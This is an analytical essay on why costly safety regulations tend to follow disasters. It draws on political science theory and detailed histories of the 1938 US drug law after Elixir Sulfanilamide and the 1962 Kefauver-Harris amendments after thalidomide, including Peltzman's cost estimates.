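# Catastrophes as the trigger for costly safety mandates

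## Why costly safety rules often wait for a disaster

Many of the most expensive safety laws followed a disaster. The American drug law of 1938 followed deaths from a poisonous liquid medicine, and the stricter amendments of 1962 followed the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused around 1960. Regulators also demanded costly changes after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout in 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011. Often somebody had proposed the same rule, or a similar one, years earlier. Political scientists have long asked why such rules are delayed. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because governments have to decide whether to impose large safety costs before any comparable disaster has happened.

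A safety mandate is a legal requirement that a firm do more for safety than it otherwise would. Its safety cost is what firms or their customers lose because of it, whether or not that is money. Premarket approval, for example, bars companies from selling a product until a regulator has cleared it. Much of its cost is delay, and some is products that nobody ever makes.

### Who pays and who gains

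The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by asking whether their costs fall on a few people or on many, and whether their benefits do. That gives four kinds of politics, which Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lays out with an example of each:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
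| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

A costly safety mandate usually belongs in the entrepreneurial cell. Such a law needs a political entrepreneur, such as a senator, campaigner or reporter, who will work on behalf of people who have not organised. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* calls the situation that produces this kind of politics "monopoly-con", meaning that only the opponents have organised.

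Suppose a safety rule would cost each of four manufacturers $100 million a year and spare each of 200 million customers a risk worth $5 a year. The rule is worthwhile, since its benefits total $1 billion a year and its costs $400 million. But each manufacturer has enough at stake to hire lawyers and lobbyists, while a customer who fully understood the issue would still not give up an afternoon for $5. Her letter to a legislator would almost certainly not decide the vote, and if the rule passes, she benefits whether or not she wrote. The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic in 1965. According to Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, Olson called a group like these customers "latent", meaning that its members share an interest but each has good reason to leave the effort to the others.

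Safety is also at a disadvantage because its benefits are uncertain. A manufacturer can estimate fairly closely what safety measures will cost next year, but their benefit is an accident that does not occur, and nobody can say which customers it would have hurt.

Competition also makes it hard for firms to act voluntarily. Suppose a safety device adds $10 to the cost of a $100 product. A firm that fits it alone must either charge $110 and lose buyers who cannot see the difference, or take the $10 out of its own margin. If the law makes every firm fit the device, the market price rises for all of them and no firm loses customers to a less careful rival. A firm may therefore be sincerely willing to accept a cost under a general rule that it would refuse to bear alone, but it will not necessarily lobby for the rule. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, by the political scientist R. Shep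 Melnick, observes that most firms are wary of new regulation at first. Some come to support the rules once they exist, because firms that have spent money on compliance want enforcement against those that have not. Melnick also cites Robert Leone's point that a firm gains from a regulation if its own costs rise by less than the market price does. If the price goes up by $10, a manufacturer that can comply for $7 gains and one that needs $14 loses. It usually becomes clear which firms will gain only after the rules have been in force for some time, so few firms in the industry support a mandate before it passes.

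This tendency has large exceptions. Between 1969 and 1973 the US Congress passed four major environmental statutes, and the ones on air and water imposed heavy costs on industry for very widely spread benefits. Some legal scholars took these laws as a refutation of Olson. Schroeder disagrees, arguing that Olson said only that diffuse groups have a harder time organising, other things being equal, and spent much of his book on how some of them manage it. But Schroeder concedes that his own account does not explain why industry failed to block the laws. Melnick points to party competition to explain the Clean Air Act of 1970. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, tried to outdo each other, and the resulting Act required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars. The Act's 1990 revision fits the theory better, because nearly every Congress of the 1980s had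 considered amendments without enacting them.

### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington, coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. He applied it loosely to disasters, symbols that catch on and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to what is now the standard meaning in the study of disasters. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1997 definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm; the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community; and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. A tanker spill fits this definition, but the COVID-19 pandemic does not, because it built up over weeks, had no single location and did not surprise the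 experts. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

Attention alone does not make a law. Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently of one another:

- The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to do something about. They learn of these from statistics, from reports on existing programmes and from focusing events.
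- The policy stream holds proposals, many of them years old, that specialists have drafted and argued over.
- The politics stream holds the party balance, the positions of interest groups and the public mood as politicians perceive it.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a large change can pass. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another subject before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so advocates may have to prepare one in advance. They add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

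Birkland compared earthquakes with hurricanes, which can do equal damage. Scientists and engineers work on earthquakes before they happen, so an earthquake strongly boosts support for measures to reduce future damage. According to Reda's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, Birkland found no comparable coalition for hurricanes, and politicians mostly responded to them with money for relief and cleanup. He also found that events affecting more people did not put more pressure on elected officials, contrary to what one might expect in a democracy.

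### How an accident moves a stalled bill

Before the Exxon Valdez oil spill, oil spill cleanup legislation had been deadlocked in Congress for fourteen years, according to the publisher's summary of *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997). Such deadlock is normal for a technical subject. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) explains that senior politicians can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest to small circles of officials and interest groups. These insiders have reason to present their subject as dull or already solved, since that keeps outsiders away.

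In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and television showed the rest of the country oiled birds and blackened beaches. Oil spills had been a matter for specialists, but now national leaders dealt with them personally. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) reports that environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often after the spill than before it and were more willing to name particular spills. Oil companies' representatives testified less and talked about oil spills in general. Increased attention to an industry is mostly negative, so environmental groups had reason to remind people of the damage and the companies had reason to avoid the subject.

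Advocates then had to connect the spill to their bill by arguing that the law would have prevented the accident or reduced its harm. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about seventeen months after the spill, substantially changing the rules on preventing and responding to spills.

Opponents in this position can succeed by delaying the debate, even if they don't win it. In 1972 Anthony Downs described how the public moves from "alarmed discovery" of a problem to gradually realising what a solution would cost, and then loses interest. Birkland therefore sees the politics after a disaster as a contest over time. One side hurries to attach its proposal to the event, while the other tries to delay the debate until people are thinking about the costs. He looks for an event's effects in the two years after it.

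The mechanism is less reliable than the Alaskan case suggests. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows at all until experience with the same problem had accumulated. Kingdon noticed a similar pattern in his interviews with transport specialists, where every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within a year of each other. Birkland now qualifies his own theory, saying that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. He also admits a selection problem, because scholars tend to study disaster-prone fields and can judge how "focal" an event was only by what followed. A collection of famous disasters that led to famous laws has the same bias, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how often disasters produce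 laws.

### New information and new attention

A disaster can show that a risk is larger than people thought, or of a kind they had not considered. It can also draw attention to a risk that specialists already understood well. *Policy Shock* (2017), a comparative study of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, allows that a crisis may bring either new evidence or a new way of seeing old facts.

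If an accident provides new information, it should change regulators' estimate of the risk by an amount that can be roughly calculated. Suppose regulators think it 90% likely that a certain type of plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years, and 10% likely that it has one once in 50 years. After an accident, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, implies that their confidence in the once-in-50 figure should rise from 10% to about 69%, and the yearly risk they expect from about 0.3% to about 1.4%. A mandate that looked too expensive at 0.3% may be worth its cost at 1.4%. But if regulators had already been certain of the once-in-50 figure, the accident should not have changed their estimate, and any mandate worth adopting afterwards would have been justified before the accident too.

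Birkland once assumed that focusing events mostly supply information about causes. He has since withdrawn this, and his account of the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows why. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and forced their way into the cockpits. Aviation security specialists already knew about the lax screening and the method of attack. Most of the measures that followed had been on their agenda for years, and the attacks gave the specialists an occasion to press for them together. Birkland notes that many provisions of the USA Patriot Act had likewise long been on the wish list of the political right. Congress passed the Act within two months of the attacks, before the commission that would investigate them existed. Even the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996, which looked like a bomb but was caused by fuel vapour in a nearly empty tank, involved a type of failure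 that engineers had considered when they designed the aircraft.

One reason attention can rise so far without any new information is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall or imagine an example. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. After a heavily filmed accident, similar accidents therefore seem more likely than they did a month earlier, even if the risk has not changed. The impression weakens as the memory fades.

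A rule that passes because of public attention can still be a good rule. The $1 billion bargain in the invented example above might never pass without a shock that makes the 200 million customers notice it, and in that case the attention corrects an earlier neglect. But the same attention can also help pass a rule whose costs far exceed the harm it could prevent, and nobody can tell from the vote alone which has happened.

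### Five questions for each case

A reader can get further by putting the same five questions to every disaster.

1. What proposal already existed? A bill that predates the accident suggests that the accident supplied mainly attention. Where there was no bill, somebody had to write one in a hurry or let the window close.

2. How long did the rule take? There are two intervals to measure, from the disaster to the law and from the law to the day on which firms had to comply. The later interval can be much the longer, and most of it passes after the public has stopped watching.

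3. What did it cost, and who paid? The firm that caused the accident may pay very little of it. Its competitors face the same mandate, customers pay higher prices, and in the case of medicines some patients wait longer for a treatment.

4. Did the remedy match the cause? What passes is often what was ready, or what the legislature had the power to enact. After the school shooting at Columbine in 1999, Birkland found, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, while Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, two things it could actually legislate about.

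5. What remained decades later? Repeal of a law leaves a public record. A loss of inspectors, or of interest, may leave the text of the law exactly as it was. As early as 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whom Melnick summarises, argued that most regulatory laws come out of brief moments of intense agitation, and that the agencies set to enforce them grow passive once the public has turned to something else.

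## Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In the autumn of 1937, a raspberry-flavoured medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The following June, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Most of the Act predated the deaths, though many accounts treat all of it as a response to them. A reform bill had been before Congress since 1933, but it did not contain the provision on new drugs.

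### The poisoning and the recall

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs, and doctors had safely used it in tablet and powder form to treat streptococcal infections. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported in June 1937 that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. No law required a safety test, although medical journals had already published studies showing that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The company sent out the first of 633 shipments in early September.

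Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard of them three days later. When its inspectors reached Massengill's offices, they found that the company had already sent telegrams asking for the product back but had not mentioned that it was lethal. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter message and put nearly its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They went through 20,000 sales slips at one establishment. They also had to find the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that none of his five patients had died, when four had. The inspector asked around town, heard about a dead lumber mill worker, and found a bottle of the elixir on the man's grave, where his family had left his medicines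 according to custom.

The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, even though the FDA had no power to seize a drug merely because it was poisonous. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered drugs that were misbranded or adulterated, and "adulterated" meant, roughly, that a drug fell short of an official standard or its maker's claimed standard. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one contained none, so the FDA could seize it as misbranded. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to ensure its recovery.

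Sources differ on how many people the elixir killed. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, written within months of the law's passage, the law professor David Cavers put the number at no fewer than 73 and perhaps over 90. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives 105, as does Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, which includes 71 adults in that total. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) gives 107, as does *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* by USP, which publishes American drug standards. Ballentine gives "more than 100".

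Reports of the fine differ because there were two cases. In October 1938 TIME's *Medicine* pages reported that the company's owner, Samuel Massengill, had accepted a fine of $16,800 in Tennessee, while EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* gives $26,000. The National Library of Medicine's official notice of judgment, *29751. Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, records a guilty plea and the $16,800 fine, and its companion notice, *29752*, records another guilty plea and a $9,300 fine. The two fines total $26,100, or about $250 for each death.

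The company paid far more to victims' families than to the government. The families had collected over $150,000 by October 1938, according to TIME, and EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* puts the final total at over $500,000. Massengill denied any responsibility, saying that his firm had supplied "a legitimate professional demand"; Watkins killed himself.

### The bill that Congress already had

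The Supreme Court weakened the 1906 Act in 1911 by holding that it did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning "false and fraudulent" claims, which required prosecutors to prove that the seller meant to deceive. The maker of Banbar, an ineffective weed extract sold as a diabetes treatment, was acquitted under this rule.

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, had a group of officials and lawyers, including Cavers, draft a replacement. Royal Copeland, a senator from New York and a physician, introduced the "Tugwell bill" on June 12, 1933, and later admitted he had not read all of it first. The bill covered cosmetics for the first time, banned false claims whatever the seller's intent, and gave the FDA control of advertising as well as labels.

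So many trades stood to lose something that, Cavers thought, every member of the House had some affected interest in his district. The main opponents wanted different things:

- Makers of packaged medicines, through the Proprietary Association, wanted to limit "multiple seizures". The FDA could seize the same product in many places at once, and the maker then had to defend it in many courts.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already policed advertising and lobbied hard to keep the FDA out. Many drug makers preferred the FTC, which could do little more to a first offender than order him to stop.
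- Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticides, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's scientific findings on safe limits.
- Publishers feared for their advertising revenue, especially if government quality grades for food made brand names less valuable.

National women's organisations were the bill's most active supporters among the public. Consumers Research, the most militant consumer group, attacked it as too weak.

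Copeland settled some of these disputes by making concessions. He dropped the food grades in 1934, and the publishers' opposition faded. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict multiple seizures, then passed the bill. The House passed its own version in June 1936 by 151 to 27, but the bill failed a day later when the House refused, by 190 to 70, to let the FDA regulate even health-related advertising. In March 1937 the Senate passed a new version with a milder limit on seizures, and the House did not act on it that year. By the time the first patients drank the elixir, both chambers had voted for some form of the law. The major open questions were who would control advertising and how far courts could review regulations.

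### What the deaths added

Cavers, who had helped to write the first of these bills, thought it "quite possible" that the poisoning would have happened even if one of them had passed. The original bill would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, so the FDA would not have had to rely on the word "elixir". But it would still have had to wait until the drug was on sale. Tugwell's drafters had worked within the existing system, in which the FDA caught violations after they occurred. Cavers believed that licensing would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted it. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to run a comprehensive licensing system for drugs.

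In November 1937 both chambers of Congress asked for an account of the deaths, and the U.S. Secretary of Agriculture responded with *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938). Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, argued publicly that the elixir was not an isolated case, citing deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, another new drug, and deaths from cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy.

Copeland then introduced a separate bill to bar companies from selling a drug that was not generally recognised as safe unless they held a government finding that it was "not unsafe for use". That would have been premarket approval in the full sense. Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a similar bill in the House, and his colleagues put a slightly altered version of it into the main bill. Cavers's comparison of the texts allows the parts of the final law to be separated by origin:

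| Provision | In the 1933 bill? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of cosmetics | Yes | Enacted |
| Ban on false claims without proof of intent | Yes | Enacted |
| Ban on drugs dangerous when used as labelled | Yes | Enacted |
| Several quality grades for each food | Yes | Dropped in 1934 |
| FDA control of advertising | Yes | Lost to the FTC in March 1938 |
| Evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale | No | Added after the deaths |

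### How the new-drug procedure worked

The U.S. Congress (1938) defined a "new drug" as one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the uses on its label. It exempted any drug already on sale under the 1906 Act whose label still made the same representations about its use. For anything else, the company had to go through these steps:

1. It sent the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, an application with full reports of its safety investigations, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how it would make the drug, and the proposed label. The Secretary could also demand samples.

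2. It waited 60 days. If officials needed longer, the Secretary could extend the wait to 180 days from the date of filing.

3. If the Secretary had not refused the application by then, it took effect automatically and the company could start selling.

The Secretary could refuse an application only after holding a hearing and finding that the safety tests were inadequate, that they failed to show the drug was safe, that the manufacturing methods were unreliable, or that there was too little information to judge. The company could appeal to a federal court, which had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Secretary could suspend an application later if new evidence showed the drug was unsafe.

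A company that applied on September 1 and heard nothing could therefore be selling its drug by the start of November. The company had to produce the evidence, and the government had to object in time to stop the sale. The Act did not require anyone to approve the drug, although the FDA's *Part II* history of the law calls the process "pre-market approval". If an overworked office missed its deadline, the drug could be sold, whereas under Copeland's separate bill the same delay would have kept it off the market.

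The procedure directly addressed the cause of the accident. It would have required Massengill to submit safety studies, which the company had never done, and Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the solvent was toxic. Massengill would not have had to show that its drug worked, although Lehnhard notes that the FDA considered effectiveness when judging safety.

### What it cost

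There is little evidence of the cost to manufacturers, and most of it is indirect. A company had to pay for tests, prepare an application and wait two to six months for its first sale. The kind of animal tests that would have shown the elixir was toxic cost little compared with the damages Massengill paid. This section exempted older drugs sold with the same claims, so the cost fell on firms introducing new products.

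The drug makers had spent five years fighting over seizures, ingredient lists and the testing of antiseptics, yet Copeland's new-drug bill passed the Senate without debate in May 1938. Perhaps they did not expect the bill to cost them much, or thought it unwise to fight a safety test so soon after the poisoning. Ballentine claimed in the FDA's own magazine that the new system stimulated medical research, but she gave no figures. The applications that companies filed also do not show how many drugs they delayed or abandoned because of the new rule.

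### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Carpenter and Sin (2007) write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars commonly see new regulatory laws as following crises or scandals. The FDA likewise credits the outcry over the deaths with pushing the 1938 Act through Congress. Votes in 1935, 1936 and 1937 show that Congress was already acting on a new law before the disaster, so Lehnhard's stronger claim that it took no action until then is wrong.

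Cavers, a participant who admitted his bias, saw "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass. Manufacturers depended on their customers' goodwill, and blocking the bill might lead customers to conclude that the manufacturers' products could not withstand regulation. The reformers would also introduce another bill. Most opponents therefore aimed for a weak law that the public would accept as a strong one.

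This resistance continued after the deaths. In March 1938 the FTC won control of food and drug advertising. On June 1 the House passed the main bill. It included a clause for the apple growers that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, had written that he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the clause. House and Senate negotiators softened it before the final votes.

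There is also little sign of sustained public pressure for the bill, although newspapers and radio carried warnings about the elixir and bereaved parents wrote to President Roosevelt. Cavers found only one occasion in five years when the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page, and that was because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

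Without the poisoning, Congress would probably still have passed a law on cosmetics, labels and false claims eventually, but without requiring a safety check on new drugs before sale. The timing is harder to judge, because a single dispute had defeated the bill in 1936 and the argument over apples might have done the same in 1938. The deaths opened a policy window for the whole bill, but the new-drug section most clearly depended on them. Its sponsors wrote that section after the poisoning rather than taking up a proposal that had been waiting for years.

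### What lasted

Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first reports from Tulsa. Most of it took effect a year later, but the new-drug section applied at once. Wax describes the lasting change as a shift in the FDA's job from mainly confiscating bad drugs to increasingly overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

Congress later extended the checks, requiring the FDA to test every batch of insulin starting in 1941 and every batch of penicillin starting in 1945. In 1962 it added the words "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the 1938 definition of a new drug. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy notes that an amended version of the Act is still in force.

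## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

In October 1962 Congress ended the 1938 procedure that let a company sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Since then a company has had to prove that its drug is safe and effective and get FDA approval before selling it. The new law followed the discovery that thalidomide, a popular sedative, caused severe birth defects. Almost all the victims were outside the United States, because the FDA had never allowed the drug on the American market. The bill that became the law had started as an attempt to lower drug prices.

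### A disaster that mostly happened abroad

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s. An overdose seemed almost impossible, and doctors also prescribed the drug for morning sickness. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, companies marketed it in 46 countries, with sales almost as high as aspirin's.

Doctors then began to see clusters of babies with a very rare defect, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are stunted or missing. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents, and about 20% of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked about the drug by name, half said they had taken it. Lenz announced his suspicion in November 1961, and William McBride in Australia independently reached the same conclusion. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with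 defects attributed to the drug.

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says she thought the evidence resembled testimonials more than rigorous clinical data. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day review period ended. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War, Kelsey had studied how drugs cross the placenta. Merrell complained to her superiors, but they supported her, and the company withdrew the application in March 1962.

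Americans took the drug anyway, because the law hardly restricted experimental use. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, explains that a company could send an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator if it labeled the drug experimental. Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Tantibanchachai says that at least 207 of these patients were pregnant, while Swann says over 600. Both give 17 affected births. Swann adds that in about seven of these cases the parents had brought the drug from abroad, which leaves about ten from Merrell's supposed trial.

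### A bill about prices

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on why drugs cost so much. Witnesses described enormous markups. Companies defended their prices by pointing to the many failures behind each successful drug, but a former medical director of a drug company testified that "they market so many of their failures". A company could patent a minor variation on an existing drug and promote it heavily, and by the time doctors learned that it was no better, the company would have something newer to sell.

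Kefauver introduced his bill in April 1961. It proposed stronger FDA powers over drug testing and effectiveness, along with changes to patent law that would have forced companies to license new drugs to competitors after three years. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it. Wilbur Cohen, who managed health legislation for the Kennedy administration, recalled in the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that the administration gave the bill little attention. He and his colleagues were busy with Medicare and education, and the patent question was "problem number 37". When Cohen's department testified in September 1961, it supported Kefauver's aims but not his bill.

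In June 1962 administration officials met privately with aides to Kefauver's opponents on the Judiciary Committee and agreed on a much weaker bill that dropped the licensing provision. Nobody had told Kefauver, who denounced the deal on the Senate floor. The weakened bill had little momentum.

The facts about thalidomide were already available by then. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins who had seen the affected children in Europe, had told the FDA about the drug's effects in April, and then Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran short reports, but few people noticed. In July Kefauver's staff gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug, and it appeared on the front page. The rest of the press followed, and in August Kennedy warned the public that the drug might still be in their medicine cabinets.

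The Senate passed a strengthened bill in August. Kefauver tried again to add a measure to lower prices and lost, according to the newspaper report *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*. The House approved the final version on October 4 by 347 to 0, as Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress* records. Kennedy signed it on October 10, less than three months after the *Post* article. The historian Richard McFadyen, who interviewed Cohen, thought there would probably have been no law at all without thalidomide.

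The 1962 amendments are a clearer case than the 1938 act of a disaster reviving an old proposal. Kefauver's hearings had covered drugs that failed to work before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. The disaster revealed nothing more about that problem, though it did provide new information about the danger of drugs in pregnancy.

### What the amendments required

Three changes affected new drugs most:

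- **Proof of effectiveness.** A company had to show that its drug did what the company claimed. Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, says that the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts. The FDA came to interpret this as meaning randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug and, where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who got it.
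- **Affirmative approval.** The FDA had 180 days to evaluate an application. If it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.
- **Oversight of trials.** Before giving a drug to people, a company had to send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trial. The FDA could stop the trial or order changes. Investigators had to keep records of who received the drug and obtain patients' consent.

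Companies also had to report adverse effects, and the FDA took control of prescription drug advertising, which it had lost to the Federal Trade Commission in 1938. TIME expected the best companies to notice little difference and some marginal ones to go out of business. It said the law might raise some prices by a few cents.

### Did the law fit the disaster?

Critics have long complained that Congress responded to thalidomide, an effective but unsafe sedative, by requiring drugs to be effective. Charles Hooper and David Henderson make this argument in an article that Econlib excerpted in December 2024. They point out that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 law, which Kelsey had used to keep thalidomide off the US market. The foreword to *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, a 1976 study by the economist Henry Grabowski, calls Congress's response "largely a non sequitur".

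The criticism is fair for the effectiveness requirement but not for the other two changes. Under the old law, Kelsey had to find fault with the application each time before the deadline. If she had been ill or less stubborn, the drug could have gone on sale without anyone at the FDA deciding that it was safe. Requiring affirmative approval removed this risk. The rules on trials addressed the American injuries even more directly, because about ten of the 17 affected births came from a "trial" that was little more than a giveaway of samples. Under the new law, Merrell would have had to submit a plan and track its patients.

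Effectiveness also has some bearing on safety, because nobody can decide whether a drug's risks are acceptable without knowing what it does for the patient. Before 1962, the FDA had concluded in some cases that a drug could not be safe unless it worked. But considering effectiveness would not have helped much with thalidomide. A sedative that causes birth defects is unacceptable for pregnant women even if it works perfectly, and the hard part was finding out that thalidomide caused them.

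The new animal tests might have missed the danger too. TIME reported that they would include pregnant animals, but *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. It does in rabbits, so the result would have depended on which species the company chose.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

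*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, is the best-known attempt to measure the law's cost. Peltzman counted "new chemical entities", drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 43.5 a year from 1959 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

A simple comparison of the two periods could mislead, because introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman therefore built a model of how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on how much they expect to sell, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and what they already have. The equation was:

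n = a + bX + cP − kN

In this equation, n is the number of new drugs in a year, X reflects the number of prescriptions sold about two years earlier, P reflects spending on doctors at that time, and N is the number of new drugs already introduced since 1945. Peltzman estimated the constants a, b, c and k from the years 1948 to 1962. The model accounted for about 80% of the variation in those years, including nearly all of the fall after 1959. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than appeared. He attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

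A fall in the number of drugs could still be good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what they do pay. If a prescription costs $4 and the patient would have paid $10 for it, the surplus is $6. He used prescription data to estimate how sales of new drugs varied with price, and calculated that one year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of about $52 million a year before the law and $10 million afterwards. Because a drug's benefits continue for years, he converted the $42 million annual difference into a lump sum at a 10% discount rate, which gave a loss of $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

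Next he subtracted the money that patients had been wasting on drugs that didn't work. He reasoned that doctors would discover this from experience and stop prescribing them, so new drugs should have lost market share in the years after they came out. But new chemical entities introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after introduction. By this measure, there had been almost no waste for the law to prevent.

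Peltzman checked this result against the opinions of experts. In the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or as poor value compared with alternatives, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. This suggested some improvement, and he used deliberately pessimistic assumptions to put a value on it. His final estimates, at 1970 levels, were:

| Effect on consumers | Amount per year |
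|---|---|
| Benefits lost because fewer new drugs appeared | $300–400 million loss |
| Less waste on ineffective drugs | $100–150 million gain at most, and less than half that if doctors learn from experience |
| Less price competition from new drugs | About $50 million loss |

The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescription drugs each year. Peltzman thought patients bore this loss and drug companies were not worse off overall, even though the cost of developing each new drug had roughly doubled. The FDA's extra spending was small, about $7–15 million in 1970.

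The dollar figures are much less certain than the fall in the number of drugs. One method of fitting the data implied that buyers were ten times as sensitive to price as another did, and Peltzman used the midpoint. He warned against reading the results too literally. The article also leaves out drug safety. In a larger study that covered it, he concluded that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the net loss bigger. He estimated the cost of the new rules as a package, without separating the loss due to the effectiveness requirement from the loss due to the oversight of trials.

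### The worldwide decline and the "drug lag"

The FDA replied that new drugs had become rarer everywhere. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, presented figures showing declines in England, France and West Germany as well as the United States. He argued that medical research had reached a plateau after the easier discoveries had been made.

Grabowski accepted that this might explain part of the decline, but he gave two reasons why the foreign figures did not rule out the American law as a cause. European governments had also tightened their rules after thalidomide. Companies also develop drugs to sell in several countries, so if the American rules made a drug unprofitable, Europeans might never get it either. This second point is plausible, but it makes a worldwide decline consistent with both explanations. Stronger evidence of the law's effect is that the American decline was steeper.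 According to the foreword to Grabowski's study, the United States had a little under half the worldwide rate of introductions before 1962 and little more than a fifth in the following decade.

Britain is the most useful comparison, because it reviewed the safety of new drugs in the 1960s but had no formal effectiveness requirement until 1971. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, found that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If the earlier ratio had held, the United States would have introduced slightly more than twice as many new drugs in 1966–71 as it did. Peltzman's model implies nearly three times as many. The comparison therefore supports a large effect, though smaller than Peltzman's, unless the American rules also held back drugs in Britain.

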